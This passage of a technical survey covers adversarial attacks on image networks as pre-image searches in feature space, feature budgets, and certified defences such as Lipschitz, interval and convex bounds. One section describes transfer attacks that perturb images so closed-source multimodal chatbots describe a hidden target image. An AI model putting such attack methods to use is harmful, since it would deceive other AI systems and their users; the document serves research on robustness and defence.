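Buss saw similar behaviour in simulated jointed figures whose targets moved in and out of reach. The pseudo-inverse worked very poorly whenever a target was out of reach. Damped least squares did much better, but Buss had to increase the damping until the figures rarely shook, which made them follow their targets less accurately. The figures had at most 16 joints, and Buss set no limits on the joint angles. An attacker has far more pixels to adjust than Buss had joints, and must also keep the perturbation within a budget.

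The linear equations can miss feature changes that are reachable and give solutions for ones that aren't, as two earlier examples show. For x³ at x = 0, they miss every solution because J is zero. In the two-feature example, the pseudo-inverse gives δ = (−0.4, 0) for η = (−0.8, 0), even though the ReLU makes that η unreachable. Running g on x + δ exposes false solutions like this one, but it can't find solutions that the linear equations missed.

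### Gradient attacks as pre-image searches

Roth and colleagues start from the best feature attack on a linear head, which moves the features z along the difference between two classes' weight vectors. The head gives class k the score w_k·z. To change the prediction from class a to class b, the attacker has to increase b's score minus a's, which a feature perturbation η changes by d·η, where d = w_b − w_a.

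To see why d is the best direction, we can split any η into a part along d and a part perpendicular to d. The perpendicular part has no effect on d·η, so dropping it leaves a shorter perturbation that works equally well. This proof applies when projecting a perturbation onto a line keeps it within the budget, as it does for an ℓ2 ball. Projection can move a perturbation outside an ℓ∞ ball, and for that budget the best attack changes every feature by the full ρ, as FGSM does with pixels.

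If class a leads class b by a margin m, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reduces the margin to zero is (m/‖d‖²)d, which has length m/‖d‖. For d = (3, 4) and a margin of 10, the perturbation is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Roth and colleagues also show that any feature change that changes the prediction from a to b has a non-negative component along d.

The attacker then needs a pre-image of z + η. Roth and colleagues note that repeatedly inverting or pseudo-inverting the Jacobian is known to be unstable, and turn to another method from robotics, the Jacobian transpose. It sets

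δ = αJᵀη

for a small positive step size α. Backpropagation computes Jᵀη, so there is no need to invert J.

Under the linear estimate, this δ changes the features by αJJᵀη. Roth and colleagues prove that if JJᵀη has a positive inner product with η, a small enough step brings the features closer to z + η. Buss's survey shows that this inner product equals ‖Jᵀη‖², which can't be negative. The condition therefore fails only when Jᵀη = 0, which means η is perpendicular to the range of J.

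But the proof covers only one small step, and says nothing about reaching the target. The pseudo-inverse divides the component of η along uᵢ by σᵢ, while the transpose multiplies it by σᵢ. The transpose therefore puts most of the input change into the directions that J already stretches most. For η = (0.2, 0.2) in the two-feature example, with the step size that Buss recommends, the methods give:

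| Method | Input change δ | Length of δ | Feature change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | (0.1, 2) | 2.00 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Damped least squares, λ = 0.1 | (0.0998, 1) | 1.00 | (0.1995, 0.1) |
| Jacobian transpose, one step | (0.100, 0.005) | 0.10 | (0.2005, 0.0005) |

The transpose step is short, but it moves the features at about 45 degrees to η. Repeating the step helps slowly because, with a fixed step size, α must stay below 0.5 to keep the first feature from overshooting further each time. Each step therefore closes at most 0.5% of the second feature's remaining gap.

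The chain rule links this method to ordinary attacks, because the gradient of a loss ℓ at the input is Jᵀ∇_zℓ. An attacker who wants class b can lower the classification loss for that class. While the network is still confident in class a, ∇_zℓ is approximately w_a − w_b = −d, so a step against the input gradient is approximately a multiple of Jᵀd, the transpose step for the best feature attack. Roth and colleagues conclude that an iterative gradient attack is closely related to solving the pre-image problem for that feature perturbation.

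The match is only approximate. As the attack makes the network less confident in class a, other classes' weight vectors enter ∇_zℓ and the target direction changes. FGSM and the ℓ∞ version of PGD also keep only the signs of the gradient's entries, so their steps are not multiples of Jᵀd.

### How the features move under attack

Roth and colleagues then measured how the features move along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the component of the feature change along d grew at a nearly constant rate over the relevant part of the line. Attacks also moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size did, and in a direction much closer to the difference between two classes' weight vectors. On average, the adversarial class overtook the original one 43% of the way along the line.

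The linear estimate predicts a constant rate along d, and for a linear head the component along d determines which of the two classes scores higher. But the result covers only one direction in feature space, so the features may still curve in others. It also covers only perturbations that an attack had already optimised. Roth and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of which network properties cause this behaviour.

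They used the large movement along d to build a detector. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift systematically towards another class, which tends to happen when the image is adversarial. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of PGD attacks and flagged 0.2% of clean images. When the attacker knew about the detector and averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image, the detector still caught 71.4% of attacks and flagged 4.5% of clean images.

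*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a different pre-image search that defeated this detector. PGD moves the features in a direction without a target at which to stop, so the network ends up abnormally confident in the wrong class. The new attack also uses PGD, but to minimise the squared distance between the image's class scores and those of a real image from another class. At a budget of 8/255, it always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the attacks, depending on its settings. When the attack also averaged this objective over random noise, the detector caught none.

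CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this attack had to match only ten numbers by adjusting 3,072 pixel values. An earlier layer would give it many more features to match.

### Optimising the image itself

The score-matching attack never solves Jδ = η. It chooses a target t in feature space and lowers the distance between g(x′) and t by changing the image x′. The gradient of ½‖g(x′) − t‖² with respect to the image is

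Jᵀ(g(x′) − t)

with J taken at the current x′. Each gradient step is therefore a Jacobian transpose step towards t, with a new linearisation every time. As with PGD, the linear estimate has to hold only over one step. The attack also returns an actual image, so there is no doubt that an input produces its features. But it can stop short of the target, either because the budget runs out or because Jᵀ(g(x′) − t) becomes zero, and a failed search does not prove that there is no pre-image.

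In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) use this approach to attack a network whose weights they can't see. They change the source image so that its activations at one layer of a second network, whose weights they can see, resemble those of an image from the target class. The attack takes ten steps, uses momentum to smooth the gradient, and limits the change to each pixel. Sabour and colleagues had earlier matched the features of two images in a similar way.

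The target features come from a real image, so at least one input produces them. That image is far outside the budget, and Inkawhich and colleagues explicitly assume that allowed pixel changes can bring the source image's features close enough to the target features. They also assume that both networks have learned similar features.

With a budget of 0.07 on CIFAR-10, Inkawhich and colleagues built images on a DenseNet-121 and tested them on a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 gave the attacker's chosen label to 75.1% of the images when the attack used the best layer they tried, compared with 42.5% for the best attack on the classification loss. On ImageNet, the same method raised the error rate from 47.8% to 80.6%, but it produced the chosen label only 2.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the best alternative. They suggest that the ImageNet networks, which are less accurate, arrange their classes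 differently in feature space. The budget of 0.07 is more than twice the 8/255 that Roth and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

Whether a close match fits within the budget depends on how the network was trained. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) searched for small pixel changes that would give one photograph the features of another, in the layer just before the output of a ResNet-50. With ordinary training, they could consistently get close to the target features while staying near the source image, but with adversarial training they needed a pixel budget much larger than the one used in training. When they removed the limit, the search on the adversarially trained network produced images that resembled the target photograph. A feature perturbation that is reachable in an ordinary network may therefore be unreachable in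 a robust one with the same architecture.

The intermediate level attack chooses a direction in feature space instead of a target point. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) start from an existing adversarial image and record the feature change Δz′ it causes at a chosen layer. They then search within the same pixel budget for a new image whose feature change Δz″ has the largest inner product with Δz′. Because a real image produced Δz′, the features are known to move in that direction.

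Huang, Katsman and colleagues compared 20 steps of a standard attack with 10 steps of that attack followed by 10 of their own. They built the images on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a DenseNet-121, both trained on CIFAR-10. With a momentum-based attack, the DenseNet's accuracy was 35.1% under the standard attack alone and 30.4% under the combination. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation and used many more steps, accuracy was 84.4% under the standard attack alone and 41.7% under the combination.

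Against the ResNet-18 itself, the same change of method weakened the momentum-based attack, raising accuracy from 5.7% to 11.3%. Moving the features further at one layer does not always do more damage to that network's output. At a later layer, the method reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 2.3%. Huang, Katsman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of nonlinear layers between a late layer and the output.

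Other methods complete the attack in feature space before looking for an image. Sarkar, Gupta and Iyengar (2019), in *Enforcing Linearity in DNN succours Robustness and Adversarial Image Generation*, compute the smallest feature shift that crosses the nearest class boundary, (m/‖d‖²)d. They then follow the gradient of the feature distance until the network's prediction changes, projecting the image back whenever it leaves the pixel budget. In their network, the last layer's weights also depend on the image, so the boundary can move during the search. They describe the resulting images as guaranteed to fool the network, but the guarantee covers only the shifted features, because the search may not find an image within the pixel budget that produces them.

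Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, argue that existing feature-level attacks waste their repeated pixel steps, because the overall effect is equivalent to a single step in feature space. For example, if the objective is a fixed weighted sum of the features, its gradient with respect to the features is the same at every step, and only the Jacobian changes. Their method perturbs the features several times, updating the direction as it goes, and then inverts the result to pixels. They report that its images fool other networks more often than those of earlier attacks. The inversion is again the pre-image problem, and the perturbed features may not have an exact pre-image.

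### Feature targets for multimodal models

By 2026, researchers were using feature targets against commercial chatbots that accept images. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) names GPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of the models attacked. The attacker can't compute gradients through these models, so the method uses several public image encoders, such as versions of CLIP, as substitutes. It makes almost invisible changes to a source image that bring its features close to those of a target image. The attack succeeds if the chatbot describes the target image instead of what a person would see.

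Many such attacks match only one summary vector for the whole image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also matches the features of individual image patches. It groups the patches into clusters, then matches source clusters to target clusters using optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. This consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks in the paper's experiments on open and closed models. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) also matches features at several intermediate layers, because the hidden model may differ from the substitute in depth or patch size.

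These extra targets make an exact pre-image less likely. ViT-B/16, a common image encoder, represents a 224 × 224 image as 196 patches with 768 features each. Each layer therefore has 150,528 features, as many as the image has pixel values, so matching two layers sets more conditions than there are values to adjust. *SGHA-Attack* also builds its targets as weighted combinations of several images' features, and there may be no image with those combined features. However, the attacker only needs to get close enough to the targets to change the chatbot's answer.

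## Comparing the size of the input budget and the feature budget

A researcher who perturbs features must choose a feature budget ρ, usually to match some input budget ε. Under the linear estimate, an input ball of radius ε maps to an ellipsoid in feature space. This ellipsoid is a ball only if J stretches its input equally in every feature direction. Otherwise, we can only find a ball that encloses the ellipsoid and a smaller one that fits inside it.

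### The enclosing ball and the ball inside

The largest singular value limits how far any input perturbation can move the features:

‖Jδ‖ ≤ ‖J‖‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖J‖

A feature ball of radius ε‖J‖ therefore contains every reachable change. No smaller ball does, because a step of length ε along v₁ moves the features by exactly ε‖J‖.

The ball inside the ellipsoid exists only if J has full row rank, meaning it has as many non-zero singular values as there are features. The smallest singular value σ_min is then positive, and for any feature change η, the pseudo-inverse gives an input change of length at most ‖η‖/σ_min that produces it. If ‖η‖ is at most εσ_min, that input change fits the budget, so a ball of radius εσ_min contains only reachable changes. Without full row rank, as in VGG-19's first pooling layer, some feature directions are unreachable, so every ball around the original features contains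 unreachable points.

If we start from ρ instead, setting ε = ρ/‖J‖ keeps every induced change inside the feature ball. A 2026 defence against backdoors in merged models uses this ratio to relate its two budgets. But these changes do not cover the whole ball. In the two-feature example, where the singular values are 2 and 0.1, ρ = 0.2 gives ε = 0.1. The reachable ellipse has half-axes of 0.2 and 0.01, so it fills 5% of the disc of radius 0.2.

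With more features, the fraction is the product of all the ratios σᵢ/‖J‖, which can be tiny even when J stretches all directions almost equally. For example, if a layer has 1,024 features and every singular value but the largest is 99% of the largest, the ellipsoid fills about 0.003% of the ball.

We could cover the whole ball by choosing ε = ρ/σ_min instead. In the two-feature example, that requires an input budget of 2. Under the linear estimate, the first feature can then change by up to 4, which is twenty times ρ.

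The unreachable part of the ball matters if the head is sensitive to it. Suppose the head computes the score z₁ + 5z₂, so its weights are (1, 5). The best feature perturbation of length 0.2 points along the weights and raises the score by 0.2 × √26 ≈ 1.02. The best input perturbation of length 0.1 points along Jᵀ(1, 5) = (2, 0.5) and raises the score by 0.1 × √4.25 ≈ 0.21. The feature attack is about five times as strong because it puts most of its budget into the second feature, which input changes barely affect. If the weights were (5, 1), the feature attack would still raise the score by 1.02, but the input attack would raise it by 1.00. How much a feature attack exaggerates the danger therefore depends on the head's weights as well as on J.

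The choice of norm can widen the gap further. For an image with n pixel values, an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to ε√n. With 150,528 pixel values, √n is about 388, so a feature ball guaranteed to contain every resulting feature change may need a radius about 388 times as large as for an ℓ2 budget of the same ε.

### Rescaling the features

A feature budget also depends on the units of the features, which are arbitrary. Suppose we multiply all the features by c and divide the head's input by c:

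g′(x) = c · g(x) and h′(z) = h(z/c)

The new network computes h(c · g(x)/c) = h(g(x)), so it gives the same output as the old one for every input and is equally robust to input perturbations. But adding η to the new features has the same effect as adding η/c to the old ones. With c = 10, the feature attack in the example gains 0.102 instead of 1.02, and with c = 0.1 it gains 10.2. The input attack gains 0.21 whatever the value of c.

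In a ReLU network, we can make this change by multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer of g by c and dividing the weights of the first layer of h by c. Training can do the same, as it did in Goodfellow and colleagues' networks with very large activations. A network can therefore become more robust to a fixed ρ but not to an attacker who changes its input.

The ratio ρ/‖J‖ partly corrects for this. Multiplying the features by c also multiplies ‖J‖ by c, so the matching input budget shrinks by the same factor as the effect of η. But the ratio doesn't correct for rescaling one feature relative to another. If we multiply only the second feature in the example by 20 and divide its weight in the head by 20, both singular values become 2. The reachable ellipse becomes a disc of radius 0.2 that fills the feature ball. The head's weights are now (1, 0.25), and the feature attack gains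 0.21, the same as the input attack.

The fivefold gap in the original example therefore came entirely from the scale of the second feature. But in a deep network, J varies with the input, so a scale that makes the ellipsoid round for one image will usually not make it round for another.

### Distances measured in pixels and in features

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) measures how far attacks move an image in both input space and feature space. The paper's own attack passes the image through the first layers of VGG-19, then changes the mean and standard deviation of each channel (a group of features that respond to the same pattern at different positions). These statistics roughly describe an image's style, such as its colours and the sharpness of its outlines. A decoder network, trained to turn features back into images, then produces the altered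 image.

The attack has no pixel budget. Its untargeted version can multiply or divide each mean and standard deviation by up to 1.5. Xu and colleagues compared the attack with PGD on classifiers defended against pixel attacks. They also passed images through the decoder without changing any features, to measure how much the decoder alone altered them. The table gives ℓ2 distances from the original image. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

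| Images and attack goal | PGD: pixels | PGD: features | Decoder alone: pixels | Decoder alone: features | Feature attack: pixels | Feature attack: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.04 | 53.78 | 1.05 | 36.52 | 2.01 | 41.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.51 | 41.71 | 1.85 | 25.13 | 4.08 | 43.38 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 19.48 | 375 | 44.98 | 193 | 69.07 | 283 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.24 | 227 | 44.67 | 214 | 54.89 | 236 |

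The feature attack changed the pixels 1.9 to 5.9 times as much as PGD did, but moved the features about as far or less. For each unit of pixel distance, PGD moved the features 2.5 to 5.7 times as far as the feature attack did. No single factor converts pixel distances to feature distances here.

These feature distances depend heavily on how Xu and colleagues scaled the features. Before measuring, they subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This removes the quantities that their attack changes, so the measured distance would have been zero with a perfect decoder. Much of the distance comes from the decoder. The measurements show that the attack mostly preserves the pattern of activity within each channel, but the change to the unscaled features could still be large.

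The feature attack nevertheless reduced one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 77.84% to 7.05%, while PGD reduced it to 41.43%. The largest pixel change averaged 0.27 for the feature attack and 0.03 for PGD. People who saw an original ImageNet photograph beside its altered version picked the altered one as more realistic 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

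Robustness in one space carried over poorly to the other. When Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD images, the success rate of PGD fell from 99.6% to 44.2%, but that of the feature attack fell only from 100% to 94.0%. Training on feature attacks instead reduced the feature attack's success rate to 73.3% and PGD's to 92.7%. Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

### Lipschitz bounds

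The radius ε‖J‖ is reliable only while J stays nearly constant. For a smooth feature map, we can restore the guarantee by adding the remainder bound (β/2)ε² to the radius. With ‖J‖ = 2, β = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the largest safe input budget falls from 0.1 to 0.098.

A kink can cause a much larger error. If we start the two-feature example at x = (−0.1, 0), the first unit is off and ‖J‖ is only 0.1, so the estimated input budget ρ/‖J‖ is 2. But a step of 2 along x₁ switches the unit on and raises the first feature by 3.8, which is 19 times ρ.

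Replacing ‖J‖ with the Lipschitz constant K of the feature map avoids this problem, because every perturbation within ε moves the features by at most Kε, even across kinks. In the example K is 2, so the safe input budget for ρ = 0.2 is 0.1 at every starting point.

The same reasoning gives a certificate for the whole network's predictions. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state it for a classifier whose scores have Lipschitz constant L. If the highest score leads the next by a margin m, the prediction is safe from any perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

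m / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because moving the score vector by a distance s can change the difference between two scores by up to √2 · s. With m = 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.71. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within this radius, but the prediction may still be wrong.

Unlike a fixed feature budget, this certificate does not depend on scale. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing the scores by a constant τ also divides L by τ. The margin shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same.

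For an ordinary network, the known bounds on L are usually too large for the certificate to be useful. Brau and colleagues therefore focus on networks designed so that each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One method keeps every weight matrix orthogonal, so all its singular values equal 1. A chain of square orthogonal layers without activations would map each input ball exactly onto a feature ball of the same size. An activation with slopes of 1 and −1, such as the absolute value, preserves this property locally, but a ReLU does not, because it sets some directions to zero. Training must also produce large margins, because with small margins the certified radii are correct but close to zero.

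In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the models' certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models. Transformers remain difficult to certify because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

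A Lipschitz constant gives only a radius. The feature ball with that radius contains every reachable change, but most of the ball may be unreachable. Bounds must follow the shape of the reachable set to describe it more closely.

### Interval bounds and convex relaxations

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each feature. It represents the possible inputs to a layer as a box with centre μ and half-widths r. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, a layer that computes Wz + b turns this into a new box with

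μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

This method handles kinks correctly. In the two-feature example at x = (0.2, 0), if each input can change by up to 0.5, the number entering the first ReLU ranges from −0.6 to 1.4, so the feature ranges from 0 to 1.4. Since the feature starts at 0.4, its change can range from −0.4 to 1. This range is exact, whereas the linear estimate gives −1 to 1.

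Interval bounds become loose because they treat features as independent. Suppose a layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and each input can change by up to 0.1. Each feature can change by up to 0.2, but they can't both do so at once, so the reachable changes fill only half of the box. If the next layer adds the two features, the result is 2x₁, which can change by at most 0.2, but the interval bound allows 0.4. Such errors can compound from layer to layer.

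Convex relaxations keep some of the relationships between features. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) build a convex set that contains every activation the allowed input perturbations can produce, then use a linear program to find its worst point. If the network classifies every point in the set correctly, no allowed perturbation can fool it. The method therefore catches every adversarial example, but it may also flag harmless inputs because the convex set is larger than the set of activations the perturbations can produce.

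The extra points come from ReLUs that could be either on or off. If a ReLU's input a ranges from −0.6 to 1.4, the tightest convex region containing the possible input-output pairs is a triangle with corners at (−0.6, 0), (0, 0) and (1.4, 1.4). When a = 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.42, and the interval box anything up to 1.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the extra points "fake activations" and explains that a relaxation may add them but must never exclude a real activation.

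No method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way can remove all the slack. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) cites work by Salman and colleagues that suggests an inherent gap between a network's actual robustness and what linear-programming relaxations can prove. Complete verifiers close the gap by splitting uncertain ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases, where each ReLU is exactly linear, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

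Relaxations are typically tighter than intervals, according to *Position* (2025), but not always. *CROWN*, a widely used method, bounds each nonlinear function between two straight lines. For a ReLU, the lower line can drop below zero, while the interval method's lower bound is never negative. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested a combination of CROWN and intervals on document classifiers trained with interval bounds. The combination certified 9.0% of predictions for each of two Mamba classifiers, while intervals alone certified 46.0% and 51.0%. These classifiers had learned weights that keep the interval bounds tight, which does not necessarily help other methods.

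### Training on points that no input may reach

A verifier encloses the reachable activations in a relaxation and rejects the network if any point in the relaxation causes a misclassification, even if no input can produce that point. Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, therefore train directly on such points. Their method, COLT, combines the verifier with an adversary that searches the relaxation for a point where verification fails.

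COLT begins with ordinary adversarial training on the input. It then freezes the first layer, encloses that layer's possible outputs in a zonotope, and trains the remaining layers on the worst points the adversary finds there. It repeats this process layer by layer, moving deeper into the network. A zonotope is a set of points of the form a + Ae, where a is the centre, A is a matrix, and every entry of e lies between −1 and 1. The adversary can search by changing e, and keeping e within its limits is as easy as limiting an ℓ∞ perturbation of pixels.

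This resembles training on a feature ball of radius ρ, since both methods use feature perturbations that may be unreachable. But COLT derives its region from the input budget and the network's weights. Unlike a ball with a hand-picked radius, this region contains every reachable change and rescales with the features.

On CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 2/255, COLT achieved a certified accuracy of 60.5% and an ordinary accuracy of 78.4%. The best concurrent results were 54.0% and 71.5%.

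The method still depends on a reasonably tight enclosure. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) found that strong adversarial points are easy to find when the enclosure is loose, and that training on them does not necessarily tighten it. COLT therefore also penalises loose enclosures. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that the penalty for a ReLU that could be on or off is the distance its input can go below zero multiplied by the distance it can go above zero. For a range of −0.6 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, which is the area of the parallelogram that a zonotope places around the ReLU.

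Later methods mostly use interval bounds for training and tighter ones for the final check. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest relaxations work best in training because they give a smoother loss. De Palma trains a network to imitate the features of an adversarially trained "teacher". The training loss interpolates between the features of an attacked image and interval bounds on the features of every allowed image. It then penalises the point in the resulting box that is farthest from the teacher's features, which again may not match the features of any allowed image.

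At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's networks averaged 81.59% accuracy on unaltered images and 70.62% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. De Palma could certify 64.43%, so the true robust accuracy lies between that and the AutoAttack figure. At 8/255, the corresponding figures were 55.18%, 36.40% and 35.05%. The gap between certified and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 6.19 to 1.35 points, but the networks misclassified about 45% of the unaltered images.

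The same verifier could certify very few images when the network had not had certified training. One teacher was 73.26% accurate under attack at 2/255, but De Palma could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images checked, with up to ten minutes of computation per image. A failure to certify an image is therefore weak evidence that an attack exists.

### Adding an error term to the linear estimate

We can also turn the linear estimate into a guarantee by adding a term that covers its error. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for transformers in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. If every input value can change by up to ε, the linear estimate maps the allowed inputs to a zonotope whose generators are the columns of J, each multiplied by ε. Zhang and colleagues keep the largest columns and add a remainder term that must cover both the dropped columns and the linearisation error.

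Zhang and colleagues used this method to check whether small changes to the vectors that represent GPT-2's input tokens could change which token an attention head attends to most. In the second layer, with changes of up to 0.001, they proved that the most-attended token could not change in 47.9% of cases. Interval bounds proved this in 26.9% of cases, and CROWN in 0.2%. Random and gradient-based searches found no change in 78.1% of cases, so the true share of cases where no change is possible is at most 78.1%. They attribute the 30-point gap between 47.9% and this upper limit to dropping columns, since they kept only 128 out of 6,144.

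The remainder must also be large enough to cover the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound that is always valid, but their deeper results use an estimate from sampled perturbations, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Sampling can miss the worst perturbation, so these results are weaker than a proof, although tests on 450 combinations of input and budget found no counterexample. For a small four-layer transformer, the proven bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

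## Experiments on the error of the linear estimate

The layer-by-layer bound can exceed the feature change after a few layers, but it assumes the worst case at every layer. Experiments on trained networks better show the errors that occur in practice. One experiment linearises the feature map itself. Most of the others examine the network's output or loss, so they provide only indirect evidence about the features.

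### Matching features through a linearised network

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs, a source and a guide. For each pair, they searched for small changes to the source's pixels that would give it the guide's features at a chosen layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. They scored each result by dividing the remaining distance to the guide's features by the original distance, so 100% means no progress and 0% means a perfect match.

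The table gives the average scores at Conv2, an early convolutional layer, and at FC7, a layer near the output with 4,096 features.

| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Remaining distance at Conv2 | Remaining distance at FC7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 10 | 66% | 12% |
| 15 | 57% | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 6% |
| 25 | 45% | 5% |

Sabour and colleagues then replaced the feature map with its linear estimate, g(x) + J(x′ − x), where x is the source image and x′ the altered one. They repeated the FC7 search with the same pixel limits. The search reduced the distance to no less than about 80% of its original value. With the real network, even a pixel limit of 5 brought the distance below 80% for all but 0.1% of the pairs.

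We can work out roughly how wrong the linear estimate must have been. Take the original distance as 1 and the pixel limit as 10, and suppose the linearisation error was at most e for both the image from the real search and the image from the linearised search. The real search ended 0.12 from the guide, so the linearised network would place that image at most 0.12 + e away. The linearised search looks for the image that the linearised network places closest to the guide, so the distance it estimates for its own image is also at most 0.12 + e, and the real distance is at most 0.12 + 2e. That real distance was at least 0.80, so e must be at least 0.34. For a typical pair, the linear estimate was therefore wrong by at least a third of the distance between two unrelated photographs.

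Differences in activation patterns may explain this, because J describes the network with the source image's pattern and the successful images had very different ones. The patterns differed at every layer examined, and more so at deeper layers. Of the FC7 units active for either the source or the altered image, only 12% were active for both. The overlap was 33% at the fifth convolutional layer, 60% at the third and 78% at the first.

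This experiment tests unusually large feature changes. The features end up at 12% of their original distance from the guide, so they must move by at least 88% of that distance, while a feature perturbation used in training may be far smaller. Sabour and colleagues also made images that only had to receive a wrong label, using a method that keeps the pixel change small. These images shared more active units with their sources, 39% at FC7 and 94% at the first convolutional layer. The linear estimate may well be more accurate for them, but most of their active FC7 units still differ from those of their sources.

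The real search also showed that, at FC7, an input change too small for most people to notice could almost produce the features of an unrelated photograph. This did not depend on what CaffeNet had learned, because the search got within 12% even on a copy with random orthogonal weights, at a pixel limit of 10. But when Sabour and colleagues used a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the FC7 search often stopped far from the guide.

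Conv2 has 186,624 features but the input has only 154,587 values, so an exact match there is usually impossible. The next layer tested has only 43,264 features, yet the search got no closer there than at Conv2, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how close an input can get.

### Linear pieces between an image and its attack

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are "too linear" to resist adversarial examples. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this with their algorithm for finding every linear piece of a ReLU network along a line. They found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many pieces, whereas it would lie within one if the network were exactly linear between the two.

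They also compared the number of pieces per unit of length on the FGSM line with the number on a line to a randomly perturbed copy of the image. The networks were trained with ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, or DiffAI, a form of certified training. The table gives median ratios.

| Dataset and training | Pieces along FGSM line ÷ pieces along random line | Pieces in ordinary network ÷ pieces in this network, along FGSM line |
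|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.36 | – |
| MNIST, PGD | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.98 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.78 | – |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.84 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 1.67 | 3.37 |

In ordinary networks, the attack direction crosses 36% more linear pieces than a random direction on MNIST and 78% more on CIFAR-10. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that robustly trained networks have up to five times fewer pieces, which matches the upper-quartile ratio of 4.94 for DiffAI on CIFAR-10. PGD training had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it slightly increased the number of pieces.

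The linear estimate can stay accurate along a line that crosses many pieces if the pieces have similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the FGSM line, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%, and they concluded that the gradient at the image is not a good guide to the network's behaviour along the line.

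But a large change in the gradient need not mean a large error in the linear estimate, which depends only on the slope along δ. Consider a function of two inputs:

f(x) = x₁ + ReLU(0.1x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.05)

At x = (0, 0) the ReLU is off and the gradient is (1, 0). If we increase x₁ from 0 to 1, the ReLU switches on halfway and the gradient becomes (1.1, 3). This is a change of about 300% of its original length, so the average difference along the line is about 150%. Yet the output rises from 0 to 1.05, close to the linear estimate of 1, because nearly all of the change in the gradient is in the x₂ direction and the perturbation changes only x₁.

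An image has thousands of such unused directions, so the 250% figure probably overstates the error in the output. Roth and colleagues found that features move steadily towards the wrong class under attack, which also suggests that the figure is too high. Sotoudeh and Thakur also show that gradients can average out. On the much longer lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, they could usually estimate the average gradient to within 5% from about 90 to 280 evenly spaced points, although the lines crossed thousands of pieces. The linear estimate, however, uses the gradient at only one point.

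The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks gives a more practical measure of the error. If the loss is nearly linear, PGD gains little over FGSM by recomputing the gradient after every step. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) tests both attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255. FGSM reduced the network's accuracy to 38.0%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.2%. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The loss was therefore far from linear before fine-tuning, even at this small budget, and much closer to linear afterwards.

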